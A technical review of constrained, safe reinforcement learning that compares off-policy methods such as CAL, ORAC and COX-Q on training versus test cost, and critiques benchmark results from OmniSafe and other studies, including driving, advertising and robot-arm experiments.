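An off-policy agent can pass its safety tests even if it incurred a high cost during training. The replay buffer accepts transitions from any policy, so the algorithm can gather data with one policy while it trains another. The training cost comes from the policy that gathers the data, so a safe test result is weak evidence that this cost was low. Even plain SAC acts differently in training and in tests, because it samples its actions in training and uses the mean action in tests. Random warm-up actions and deliberate exploration increase the difference.

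On-policy methods have to gather data with the policy they are training. Li and colleagues point out that one cost limit therefore covers both training and testing, whereas an off-policy method needs something extra to control the cost it incurs while collecting data. On-policy training still isn't safe, because a half-trained policy that breaks the limit in tests also breaks it in training.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that researchers should judge safety during training by everything the agent did, not by separate test episodes. They propose the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a run of a million steps may incur a total of 25,000. An agent that incurs 100 per episode for its first 200 episodes and 10 for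 the other 800 reaches 28,000. It exceeds the limit, although its final policy incurs only 40% of the cost allowed per episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate does not distinguish a steady cost from a wildly oscillating one, and that a very long run can average away a bad start.

Wu and colleagues report training cost separately from test cost. Their algorithm, CAL, has no special exploration policy; it lowers the training cost because a cautious actor gathers the data. They also tested it on a live advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to stay fixed for a week at a time while it generated 51.2 million records. The aim was to maximise advertisers' payments while giving each advertiser a target return on investment, so missed targets affected real advertisers during data collection. In the last two of four weeks, CAL missed the target at rates of 18.2% and 17.3%,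 compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods, and it brought in more than twice the payments of any of them.

### Optimistic exploration

Caution can hinder exploration. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes two faults in how SAC and TD3 explore. Both algorithms train the actor on a low estimate of reward. If that estimate has a false peak, the actor settles on it and rarely tries the actions that would reveal the error. Both algorithms also explore with symmetric random noise, so half the time the noise pushes the agent back toward actions that recent policies have already tried.

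Optimistic actor-critic keeps the low estimate for training and uses a high one to gather data. At every step it does the following.

1. It computes a high estimate of reward, the mean of the two critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
2. It finds the gradient g of that estimate with respect to the action, at the policy's mean action μ.
3. It shifts the mean in the direction that raises the estimate, as far as a trust region allows.
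4. It samples an action around the new mean, with the policy's usual spread, and stores the result in the buffer.

The trust region limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to a value δ. For a Gaussian policy with covariance Σ, the shifted mean is

μ_E = μ + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg).

With a single action dimension, this is a shift of √(2δ) standard deviations regardless of the gradient's size. Too much optimism can mislead the agent about which actions to try, but the training targets don't use the optimistic estimates. The clearest gain was on the humanoid, where the method averaged 5,033 compared with 4,586 for SAC, with both making four training steps per iteration. The method made no difference on the walker.

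This procedure does not take cost into account. For example, the robot whose action sets its distance from a hazard's edge enters the hazard on about 2.3% of its steps when that distance has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If reward rises toward the hazard and δ is 0.5, the exploration mean moves to 0.09, and the robot enters on 16% of its steps. The policy it is learning has not changed, so its test cost stays the same.

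### ORAC and low estimates of cost

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add cost to the exploration rule. Their algorithm, ORAC, extends Worst-Case SAC, which limits the average cost over the worst outcomes. It shifts the mean action toward higher values of

Q_r^high − λ̄ Q_c^low, with λ̄ = max(0, λ + Q_c^low − d),

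where Q_r^high is a high estimate of reward and Q_c^low is a low estimate of the tail cost. The weight λ̄ falls below the learned multiplier when the low cost estimate is under the limit and rises above it otherwise.

The low estimate leads the agent to try actions that might be safe, and therefore actions whose cost is uncertain. Suppose that several critics' cost estimates for an unfamiliar action average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the discounted limit is 2.5. ORAC usually subtracts one standard deviation, so its exploration rule uses a cost of 2, which is below the limit, and reduces the weight on cost. CAL adds half a standard deviation, so it would use 3.5.

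To show why this might help, McCarthy and colleagues adapted a small maze from earlier work on risk-averse learning, adding costs along its two paths. The short path to the goal usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4. With a limit of 5 on the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, only the long path meets the constraint. They trained ten agents with each algorithm for 500,000 steps. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, all ten ORAC agents found the long path, compared with six for Worst-Case SAC and none for SAC-Lag, which constrains only the mean. When the guard appeared in 10%, the figures were eight, three and none. McCarthy and colleagues attribute Worst-Case SAC's failures to overestimating the cost of the long path, which kept the agent from exploring it enough to correct the estimate.

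ORAC's reported average time to find the path was also shorter, at 230,000 steps against 308,000 for Worst-Case SAC in the 15% case. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. The successful Worst-Case SAC runs must therefore have averaged 180,000 steps, which is faster than ORAC, so ORAC's benefit in that case was that it found the path more reliably.

The results in Safety-Gymnasium were closer. The table shows final test results with a limit of 10 per 400-step episode on the average undiscounted cost of the worst half or worst quarter of episodes. Each entry gives the reward, with that average cost in brackets.

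| | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC, worst half | 33.8 (8.7) | 14.2 (11.9) |
| ORAC, worst half | 34.2 (8.9) | 13.9 (9.6) |
| Worst-Case SAC, worst quarter | 32.1 (10.6) | 10.1 (11.4) |
| ORAC, worst quarter | 32.8 (10.0) | 11.2 (12.7) |

Most of these differences are smaller than the standard deviation across the ten training runs. In a simulated building with random power cuts, ORAC earned 8% more reward than Worst-Case SAC at nearly the same tail cost, and both stayed within the limit.

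More optimistic cost estimates did not always make the final policy less safe. On PointButton1, subtracting half a standard deviation from the cost estimate gave a tail cost of 14.3, averaged over only four runs, and subtracting a whole one gave 9.6. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the more optimistic agent gathered more useful experience about actions with uncertain estimates.

All these costs come from test episodes. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a safe policy at deployment.

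### How COX-Q limits the cost of exploring

COX-Q, from Li and colleagues, keeps the optimistic shift but is also designed to hold the cost during training under the limit. It controls the direction and length of the shift and the size of the trust region.

If the mean cost estimate is within the limit, the agent moves in the direction of the reward gradient g_r alone. The paper's pseudo-code differs by also subtracting λ times the cost gradient in this case. Above the limit, the agent starts with the direction g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the gradient of the low cost estimate. If a small step in that direction would lower the reward estimate or raise the cost estimate, the algorithm uses the nearest direction that does neither.

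Suppose the action has two components, speed and steering, with equal variance. Going faster raises reward, so g_r = (1, 0). Going faster and steering left both raise cost, so g_c = (1, 1).

| λ | Original direction | Problem | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.8, −0.2) | cost rises | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 0.7 | (0.3, −0.7) | none | (0.3, −0.7) |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | reward falls | (0, −2) |

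At λ = 0.2, the correction makes the robot steer right as it speeds up, which keeps the predicted cost constant. At λ = 2, it stops the robot from braking and leaves only the steering. In this example, the projection has the same effect on this one decision as moving λ to the nearest value between 0.5 and 1. A global multiplier that is temporarily too low or too high therefore harms exploration less.

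The algorithm next calculates how much the mean cost estimate would rise along the chosen direction and shortens the step so that the estimate does not exceed the discounted limit d. If the estimate is 2.3, the limit is 2.5 and a full step would add 0.5, the agent takes 40% of the step. If the estimate is already over the limit, the agent shifts only in a direction that lowers it and otherwise uses its ordinary policy, which may itself be unsafe. The limit applies to predicted future cost, so a robot that has already used up its cost allowance for the episode is treated no more strictly than one that has used none.

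**Trust region.** Finally, COX-Q adjusts δ from the average cost of recent transitions, so that exploration shrinks when the agent has been exceeding its limit and grows when it has cost to spare. (The printed formula would do the opposite, presumably because of a sign error.)

The rules for direction and length both depend on the cost critic, and Li and colleagues state that they assume its estimates are accurate. Suppose the limit is 2.5, the true cost is 3.0 and the critic's estimate is 2.0. The algorithm then allows another 0.5 when the agent is already 0.5 over the limit. Underestimation is the usual error early in training, when exploration is most dangerous. The adjustment of δ uses measured costs, so it can catch the error, but only after the agent has incurred those costs. CAL and ORAC have the same difficulty. A critic with no initial information about a hazard learns its cost from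 transitions in which the agent entered it, so none of these methods can guarantee safe learning.

### Results on velocity and navigation tasks

On the velocity tasks, COX-Q's training cost stayed steady near the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training, while each baseline had a higher cost on at least one task. To separate the effect of the exploration rule from that of the critics, Li and colleagues ran two variants with the same truncated quantile critics, one with ORAC-style exploration and one with no optimistic exploration. Both forms of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, but COX-Q's rule kept the increase within the limit.

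The choice of exploration rule made little difference in navigation, where Li and colleagues see underestimated costs as the main problem. They suggest that reward and cost gradients seldom conflicted there because sparse signals leave most gradients close to zero and largely random in direction. The agent also began over its cost limit, which made the exploration step small and the rules more alike.

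### Unsafe events in the driving tests

Li and colleagues provide the most informative comparison of safety in training and testing, using the driving simulator SMARTS. They trained a car to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, turn left at a T-junction, and overtake on a highway. The car received reward for distance travelled and for reaching its goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode.

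This design followed others that had failed. When episodes continued after an accident, the buffer filled with useless data from a car stranded off the road. When leaving the road cost less than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles.

The cost limit was 0.01, so the agent exceeded it throughout training and the rules for unsafe regions applied nearly all the time. Li and colleagues switched off the adjustment of δ because it would have shrunk exploration to nothing. They gave the ORAC-style agent the same type of critics as COX-Q, so that the two differed in how they explored. They trained each method for 512,000 steps with one random seed, then tested it on 2,000 driving episodes.

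The table gives the number of test collisions, then the number of unsafe events in training (collisions and leaving the road, not counting the first 5,120 steps).

| | Intersection | T-junction | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 183; 4,969 | 195; 5,513 | 331; 3,697 |
| SAC-Lag | 33; 1,755 | 55; 1,965 | 194; 1,570 |
| CAL | 23; 739 | 36; 1,675 | 186; 1,544 |
| ORAC-style exploration | 18; 3,589 | 28; 3,837 | 97; 3,215 |
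| COX-Q | 12; 1,123 | 21; 1,794 | 99; 1,665 |

PPO, the only on-policy method here, had the most unsafe events during training in every scenario. It gathers data with the same policy it tests, but that policy was still poor after half a million steps. Liu and colleagues likewise found that on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks when their training budget ran out.

The off-policy methods rank differently on safety in testing than in training. ORAC-style exploration had fewer test collisions than CAL in all three scenarios, but two to five times as many unsafe events in training. It also timed out in 887 of its 2,000 overtaking runs, whereas COX-Q never did. Excluding timeouts, the ORAC-style agent collided in 8.7% of its overtaking runs and COX-Q in 5.0%. Their collision rates in the table are nearly equal only because the table includes the timed-out runs.

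COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL in every scenario, but more unsafe events in training. The tradeoff is clearest at the intersection, where COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training and ten fewer collisions and departures from the road per 2,000 test runs. On real streets, its policy would need about 77,000 trips through the intersection to make up for the extra accidents in training. In a simulator those accidents harm nobody, so COX-Q would be the better choice if its test advantage held across seeds. But each method was trained only once, so a gap as small as 12 collisions against 23 could be due to chance.

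## Sample efficiency and measured results

The driving experiments trained each method only once. Two larger benchmarks repeat every run with several random seeds, so they better show how well the plain Lagrangian algorithms work and how many environment steps they save. The results of the two benchmarks differ, by a factor of three on one task.

### OmniSafe's off-policy results

OmniSafe tested DDPG, TD3 and SAC with plain and PID multipliers on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with an undiscounted cost limit of 25 per episode. Training lasted one million steps on most velocity tasks. It lasted three million on the humanoid, which apparently had not learned to run after one million, and on the navigation tasks, whose randomness makes Q-functions harder to estimate. The table shows the reward for five of the ten tasks, with the cost in brackets, and gives standard deviations for both.

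| | Ant | Walker | Humanoid | CarGoal1 | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG-Lag | 1,271 ± 582 (33 ± 13) | 2,239 ± 401 (33 ± 20) | 2,060 ± 486 (20 ± 4) | 22.8 ± 8.8 (17 ± 21) | 17.2 ± 10.0 (20 ± 32) |
| TD3-Lag | 1,944 ± 759 (63 ± 47) | 2,996 ± 74 (23 ± 17) | 5,752 ± 157 (11 ± 24) | 7.3 ± 5.3 (34 ± 31) | 25.3 ± 2.7 (28 ± 16) |
| SAC-Lag | 1,897 ± 1,214 (6 ± 8) | 2,676 ± 300 (31 ± 32) | 5,940 ± 122 (18 ± 6) | 10.8 ± 11.3 (23 ± 29) | 21.5 ± 7.0 (19 ± 10) |
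| DDPG, PID | 2,078 ± 705 (18 ± 7) | 1,379 ± 897 (15 ± 13) | 1,082 ± 486 (15 ± 20) | 19.4 ± 14.6 (18 ± 21) | 19.9 ± 5.3 (23 ± 14) |
| TD3, PID | 2,410 ± 217 (45 ± 38) | 2,770 ± 67 (7 ± 9) | 6,179 ± 106 (6 ± 6) | 27.3 ± 4.5 (10 ± 12) | 18.8 ± 7.9 (12 ± 9) |
| SAC, PID | 1,941 ± 482 (14 ± 7) | 1,252 ± 722 (41 ± 73) | 6,107 ± 113 (6 ± 10) | 16.2 ± 12.7 (7 ± 15) | 15.9 ± 6.7 (28 ± 15) |

None of the three base algorithms is consistently best. With a plain multiplier, SAC's average cost was within the limit on nine of the ten tasks, DDPG's on seven and TD3's on six. Among the plain versions that met the limit, SAC earned the most reward on five tasks, TD3 on three and DDPG on two. With a PID multiplier, TD3 was best by the same measure on four tasks, SAC on three and DDPG on two, and all three exceeded the limit on the remaining task, the hopper. Overall, the algorithms met the limit less often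 with the PID multiplier (19 of 30 cases) than with the plain one (22 of 30).

Some of these results are weak evidence of how well the algorithms handle a constraint. On the humanoid, unconstrained SAC seldom ran fast enough to break the speed limit, so its cost was only 41 per episode and its reward, 6,040, was barely higher than SAC-Lag's. On Ant, unconstrained DDPG earned a reward of 861, less than either constrained version. A constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward, so DDPG must have been far from its best policy, and perhaps the penalty on speed made walking easier to learn.

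### A second evaluation, with CVPO

Liu and colleagues re-evaluated the SAC and TD3 versions by running OmniSafe's code with its default settings on eight tasks. They trained five agents per method and tested each for 100 episodes, using the same number of training steps and the same cost limit as OmniSafe.

The comparison also included constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), an off-policy method from 2022 that avoids the direct loop between actor and multiplier. CVPO first solves a convex optimization problem over sampled actions to find an improved policy that respects the cost limit and stays close to the current one. It then trains the actor to imitate that policy. The sampling makes CVPO slow to compute, as Wu and colleagues point out, although it needs relatively few environment steps.

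The last row shows SAC-SGPC, which is SAC-Lag with Liu and colleagues' guidance toward lower-cost actions.

| | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 1,331 ± 1,789 (22 ± 33) | 932 ± 156 (17 ± 34) | 5,974 ± 362 (0.5 ± 4) | 20.6 ± 10.3 (21 ± 24) | 32.6 ± 4.8 (27 ± 47) |
| TD3-Lag | 2,540 ± 363 (20 ± 16) | 1,096 ± 344 (73 ± 111) | 6,085 ± 497 (29 ± 40) | 23.5 ± 3.0 (24 ± 22) | 34.7 ± 5.0 (17 ± 29) |
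| SAC, PID | 1,618 ± 1,558 (28 ± 42) | 1,128 ± 230 (34 ± 68) | 5,697 ± 966 (9 ± 25) | 26.2 ± 1.7 (27 ± 24) | 33.2 ± 4.6 (22 ± 27) |
| TD3, PID | 1,506 ± 1,582 (14 ± 21) | 1,058 ± 313 (32 ± 48) | 5,926 ± 1,082 (24 ± 23) | 23.9 ± 1.9 (23 ± 22) | 35.2 ± 4.5 (21 ± 26) |
| CVPO | 1,659 ± 745 (11 ± 15) | 1,244 ± 550 (11 ± 10) | 3,006 ± 1,607 (2 ± 6) | 26.8 ± 1.8 (25 ± 25) | 32.4 ± 4.4 (25 ± 37) |
| SAC-SGPC | 2,886 ± 96 (7 ± 9) | 1,121 ± 85 (4 ± 7) | 6,006 ± 269 (0 ± 0) | 25.6 ± 1.4 (13 ± 17) | 29.4 ± 9.2 (14 ± 20) |

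CVPO was the most reliable of the existing methods at meeting the cost limit. Its average cost was within the limit on seven of the eight tasks and 25.1 on the other. SAC-Lag met the limit on only four tasks and TD3-Lag on five. CVPO also earned the most reward on PointGoal1, but on the humanoid it earned about half as much as the other methods. Liu and colleagues had changed CVPO's update frequency and episode length to match their other experiments, so these may not be its best results.

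In these results, SAC-Lag no longer looks like the safest of the plain versions. Its cost is nearly equal to TD3-Lag's, and TD3-Lag gets almost twice the reward. OmniSafe had found SAC-Lag much safer on Ant, with a cost of 6 against 63 for TD3-Lag.

### Results at limits of 5 and 15

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with tighter limits, which provides a useful check on the training. Every policy that meets a limit of 5 also meets a limit of 15 or 25, so the best permitted reward cannot fall as the limit rises.

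| | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3-Lag | 966 (390) | 1,124 (7) | 1,096 (73) |
| Walker, SAC-Lag | 578 (10) | 1,230 (23) | 921 (27) |
| Walker, SAC-SGPC | 2,601 (0.1) | 2,790 (2) | 2,831 (1.5) |
| PointGoal1, TD3-Lag | 22.7 (4) | 23.9 (16) | 23.5 (24) |
| PointGoal1, CVPO | 25.8 (7) | 26.4 (18) | 26.8 (25) |
| PointGoal1, SAC-SGPC | 18.7 (2) | 19.4 (4) | 25.6 (13) |

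The behavior of TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag depended little on the cost limit. On the hopper, TD3-Lag's cost was 78 times the tightest limit but well within the middle one. On the walker, SAC-Lag exceeded all three limits and earned less reward at a limit of 25 than at 15. At a limit of 5, SAC-SGPC found a policy with more than four times SAC-Lag's reward and almost no cost.

The plain multiplier worked much better on PointGoal1. TD3-Lag's cost followed the limit closely, and cutting the limit from 25 to 5 reduced its reward by only 3%. SAC-SGPC used less than half of the allowed cost at the tighter limits and got less reward than TD3-Lag.

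### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Both sets of baselines come from OmniSafe's code, yet the results for SAC-Lag differ widely on some tasks.

| SAC-Lag | OmniSafe | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 ± 4 (0 ± 0) | 3,322 ± 3,430 (195 ± 389) |
| Walker | 2,676 ± 300 (31 ± 32) | 921 ± 536 (27 ± 37) |
| Hopper | 963 ± 292 (20 ± 28) | 932 ± 156 (17 ± 34) |
| CarGoal1 | 10.8 ± 11.3 (23 ± 29) | 34.8 ± 4.4 (26 ± 26) |
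| PointGoal1 | 21.5 ± 7.0 (19 ± 10) | 20.6 ± 10.3 (21 ± 24) |

On HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues' figures are consistent with four safe agents and one failed agent that exceeded the speed limit on nearly every step. If one run in five fails on average, three runs would all succeed about half the time, so a benchmark that small could easily miss the problem. But chance does not explain why the four safe agents earned only about 1,600 each, if that reading is correct, while OmniSafe's agents consistently earned about 2,830.

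OmniSafe's averages on these tasks seem to come from very few runs. Its published script lists five seeds, but every cost it reports for the velocity tasks with a million training steps is a multiple of 1/30, allowing for rounding. Testing three agents for ten episodes each would produce this pattern.

The CarGoal1 task may have differed between Liu and colleagues' tests and OmniSafe's. Liu and colleagues' SAC-Lag agents earned 97% as much reward as OmniSafe's unconstrained SAC agents, at half the cost. There is a similar discrepancy on PointButton1, where CPO, an on-policy method, earned 12.0 after three million steps in Liu and colleagues' tests but only 4.0 after ten million in OmniSafe's. Extra training should not make an agent that much worse, so the settings or obstacles probably differed. Liu and colleagues describe a lidar with 90 readings for each type of object, and an agent with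 a coarser sensor would find it harder to steer around hazards.

Learning rates may also matter. Liu and colleagues list an actor learning rate 60 times lower for navigation than for the velocity tasks, and a multiplier learning rate 20 times lower. A benchmark that used the same rates for both kinds of task could get very different results.

Such differences also occur in unconstrained algorithms. OmniSafe compared its basic algorithms with those in two other libraries, and on Ant the average reward for DDPG was 861 in OmniSafe, 309 in Tianshou and 2,655 in Stable-Baselines3. A new method that beats SAC-Lag by 30% in one paper might therefore lose to another implementation of SAC-Lag.

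### Averages that hide failed runs

A constraint on average cost applies to each trained policy, but benchmark tables usually also average over several policies. A method can therefore appear to satisfy the constraint even when some of its policies violate it.

On the swimmer, a snake-like robot, OmniSafe reports an average cost of 22.7 ± 32.1 for SAC-Lag. Three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 68.1 would give exactly these figures. DDPG-Lag's average cost of 15.0 ± 21.2 on the hopper fits costs of 0, 0 and 45. Both averages are within the limit of 25, but with these costs one run in three would be well over it. Liu and colleagues' figure for SAC-Lag on the hopper, 17.1 ± 34.1, fits one run at about 85 and four at zero.

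The two benchmarks' standard deviations are also not directly comparable. OmniSafe's appear to measure variation between agents, while Liu and colleagues' cover 500 episodes and so include variation between episodes of the same agent. A standard deviation of 24 on PointGoal1 could come from five similar agents that occasionally drive into a hazard, which a limit on the average allows. Neither benchmark reports the share of agents within the limit, which would be more informative.

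Removing outliers can hide failures too. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a chart of costs during on-policy training omits all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of zero. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 99, so this filter would remove the only unsafe episode. The benchmark tables do not use this filter.

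### Comparison with on-policy methods

The agents in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* trained for ten million steps on every task, which is ten times the off-policy budget on most velocity tasks and 3.3 times the budget on the humanoid and navigation tasks. The table compares the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO with whichever of the six off-policy versions achieved the highest reward within the constraint limit.

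| | Best off-policy version within the limit | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,078 (18), DDPG with PID | 3,262 (12) | 3,042 (20) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 (0), SAC-Lag | 2,946 (3) | 2,885 (9) |
| Hopper | 1,093 (15), DDPG-Lag | 962 (14) | 1,392 (11) |
| Walker | 2,996 (23), TD3-Lag | 2,982 (13) | 3,207 (15) |
| Humanoid | 6,179 (6), TD3 with PID | 6,624 (6) | 6,551 (60) |
| CarGoal1 | 27.3 (10), TD3 with PID | 13.3 (22) | 27.0 (27) |
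| PointGoal1 | 21.5 (19), SAC-Lag | 13.0 (26) | 18.5 (23) |

With a tenth of the data, the best off-policy versions came within 7% of the reward of the better on-policy method (PPO-Lag or TRPO-Lag) on HalfCheetah and the walker. On the two goal tasks, they matched or beat both on-policy methods with less than a third of the data. But they reached only 64% of PPO-Lag's reward on Ant and about a third of TRPO-Lag's on the swimmer.

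This comparison favours the off-policy algorithms, because choosing the best of six versions after seeing the results also selects for luck. Using SAC-Lag for every task would have given a score of 10.8 on CarGoal1, not 27.3. The on-policy agents may also have reached their final scores long before ten million steps, so the ratio of the two budgets does not measure the actual saving in steps.

Liu and colleagues trained off-policy and on-policy methods for the same number of steps. After three million steps on PointGoal1, SAC-Lag reached a reward of 20.6, compared with 7.1 for CPO and 9.9 for CUP, which are both on-policy. All three had a cost of about 20. OmniSafe's CPO agents took up to ten million steps to reach a reward of 20.5 on this task, at a cost of 29, which suggests that SAC-Lag needs perhaps a third as much data here. The advantage was less clear on the velocity tasks. On the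 hopper, CUP reached a reward of 1,386 at a cost of 11, a higher reward than SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag or either SGPC version.

Comparing methods after the same number of training steps favours off-policy ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO and CUP, which are on-policy, were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. On-policy methods also need different settings for short runs. OmniSafe's script normally collects 20,000 steps per training round, but for a run of one million steps it collects only 2,048, so that the agent still gets about 500 rounds rather than 50.

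Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by running their on-policy baselines for five million steps. On each task, CAL earned about as much reward as the on-policy method with the highest final reward, although IPO, an on-policy method, did better on several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the limit on every task.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how long each step takes. A fast simulator may run ten million steps quickly, and PPO-Lag's small spread on Ant, 80 compared with 1,214 for SAC-Lag, is then a good reason to run them. A physical robot that takes 20 steps a second needs about 14 hours for one million steps and almost six days for ten million.

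### The update-to-data ratio

An off-policy algorithm can need fewer environment samples if it trains more on the data it already has. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. If each update closes 1% of the remaining gap between a critic's estimates and their targets, 20 updates close 18%, so the critic can learn much more between environment steps. With a minibatch of 256, 20 updates per step use each stored transition 5,120 times on average, compared with 256 times for one update per step.

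CAL runs 20 rounds of updates per environment step on most tasks, 10 on the humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah. On navigation tasks it has six cost critics and two reward critics, so it makes 160 critic updates per step, compared with three for SAC-Lag with one round per step. A GPU can train the critics in parallel, but the 20 rounds have to run one after another. If each round takes 10 milliseconds, a million steps need 56 hours of updates, compared with under three hours at one round per step.

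More updates can also increase bias, because the actor keeps moving toward actions with high critic estimates without new experience to correct the critics' errors. When Wu and colleagues raised the update ratio from 1 to 10 and 20 for their off-policy baselines on the hopper and PointButton2, reward improved but constraint satisfaction did not. They count CAL's ability to use a high ratio as one of its main advantages, but this test makes it unlikely that the extra updates alone explain CAL's better safety.

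Li and colleagues nevertheless cut CAL's ratio to one in their comparison with COX-Q, because a high ratio made CAL too cautious when costs were 0 or 1. The multiplier λ may be part of the reason, since CAL changes it at every gradient update. With a ratio of 20, that allows 8,000 changes during a 400-step navigation episode. If the cautious cost estimate is above the limit, λ can rise substantially before the episode provides any evidence that the policy is safe. Lowering the multiplier's learning rate in proportion to the ratio would test this explanation, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

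Li and colleagues' choice to make few updates was reasonable for their tasks, but CAL gets much of its sample efficiency from making many. Their results therefore compare CAL with COX-Q when both make few updates, and do not contradict Wu and colleagues' results with many updates.

### Four weeks of advertising bids

Wu and colleagues' advertising trial covered 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The platform normally calculates a bid by multiplying the predicted chances of a click and a purchase by the predicted value of the order, then dividing by the advertiser's target return on investment. The learned policy multiplies this bid by a number between 0.5 and 1.5. Each advertiser switched among policies trained with different algorithms, so differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

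| | Week 3: payments (targets missed) | Week 4: payments (targets missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | 0 (22.6%) | 25.6 (22.7%) |
| SAC with PID | 29.7 (23.1%) | 58.2 (23.1%) |
| CVPO | 25.2 (21.4%) | 51.1 (20.5%) |
| CUP | 59.5 (20.9%) | 95.8 (19.5%) |
| CAL | 208.7 (18.2%) | 226.4 (17.3%) |

The size of CAL's lead in payments is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures to protect business data. Worst-Case SAC has a payment of exactly zero in week 3 and still missed 22.6% of its targets, so zero probably represents the lowest result rather than no payments. If so, the methods can be compared by the differences between their payments but not by the ratios.

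After several weeks, CAL still missed more than a sixth of the targets, and its lead over CUP was only two to three percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that CAL can work at a commercial scale, but not that it reliably satisfies a constraint there.

It also tests a different kind of efficiency from the simulated benchmarks. Data was plentiful, but the policy could change only once a week, so an algorithm had to learn as much as it could from a large batch before its next deployment. This suited off-policy learning but put CUP, which normally collects fresh data for each update, at a disadvantage.

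### Pouring coffee with a real robot arm

Honari and colleagues trained Meta SAC-Lag, which adjusts its own cost limit and temperature, on a physical Kinova Gen3 arm. The arm had to carry a full mug of coffee to a cup and pour it in. The policy controlled the mug's velocity in three directions and its tilt. The reward depended on the mug's distance from the cup until the mug was within 5 centimetres, and then on how close its tilt was to the pouring angle. A collision or a spill counted as a violation.

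The researchers also trained four versions in simulation and ran them on the real arm. Three had a penalty on acceleration in the reward, and two of those also treated spilling as a violation. The added reward terms raised the success rate, while the spilling constraint made the movement less jerky with similar acceleration. A constraint can therefore produce smooth motion without a hand-designed penalty for it, but with a somewhat lower success rate.

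The agent trained on the real arm performed about as well as the simulated ones, though sensor noise and motor limits slightly reduced its performance. Honari and colleagues compared only versions of their own algorithm on the arm, so the experiment shows that this kind of training is feasible on hardware, but not whether plain SAC-Lag would have done as well. Training time is clearer for the four-legged Minitaur, which learned to walk in an hour and a half with a constrained form of SAC.
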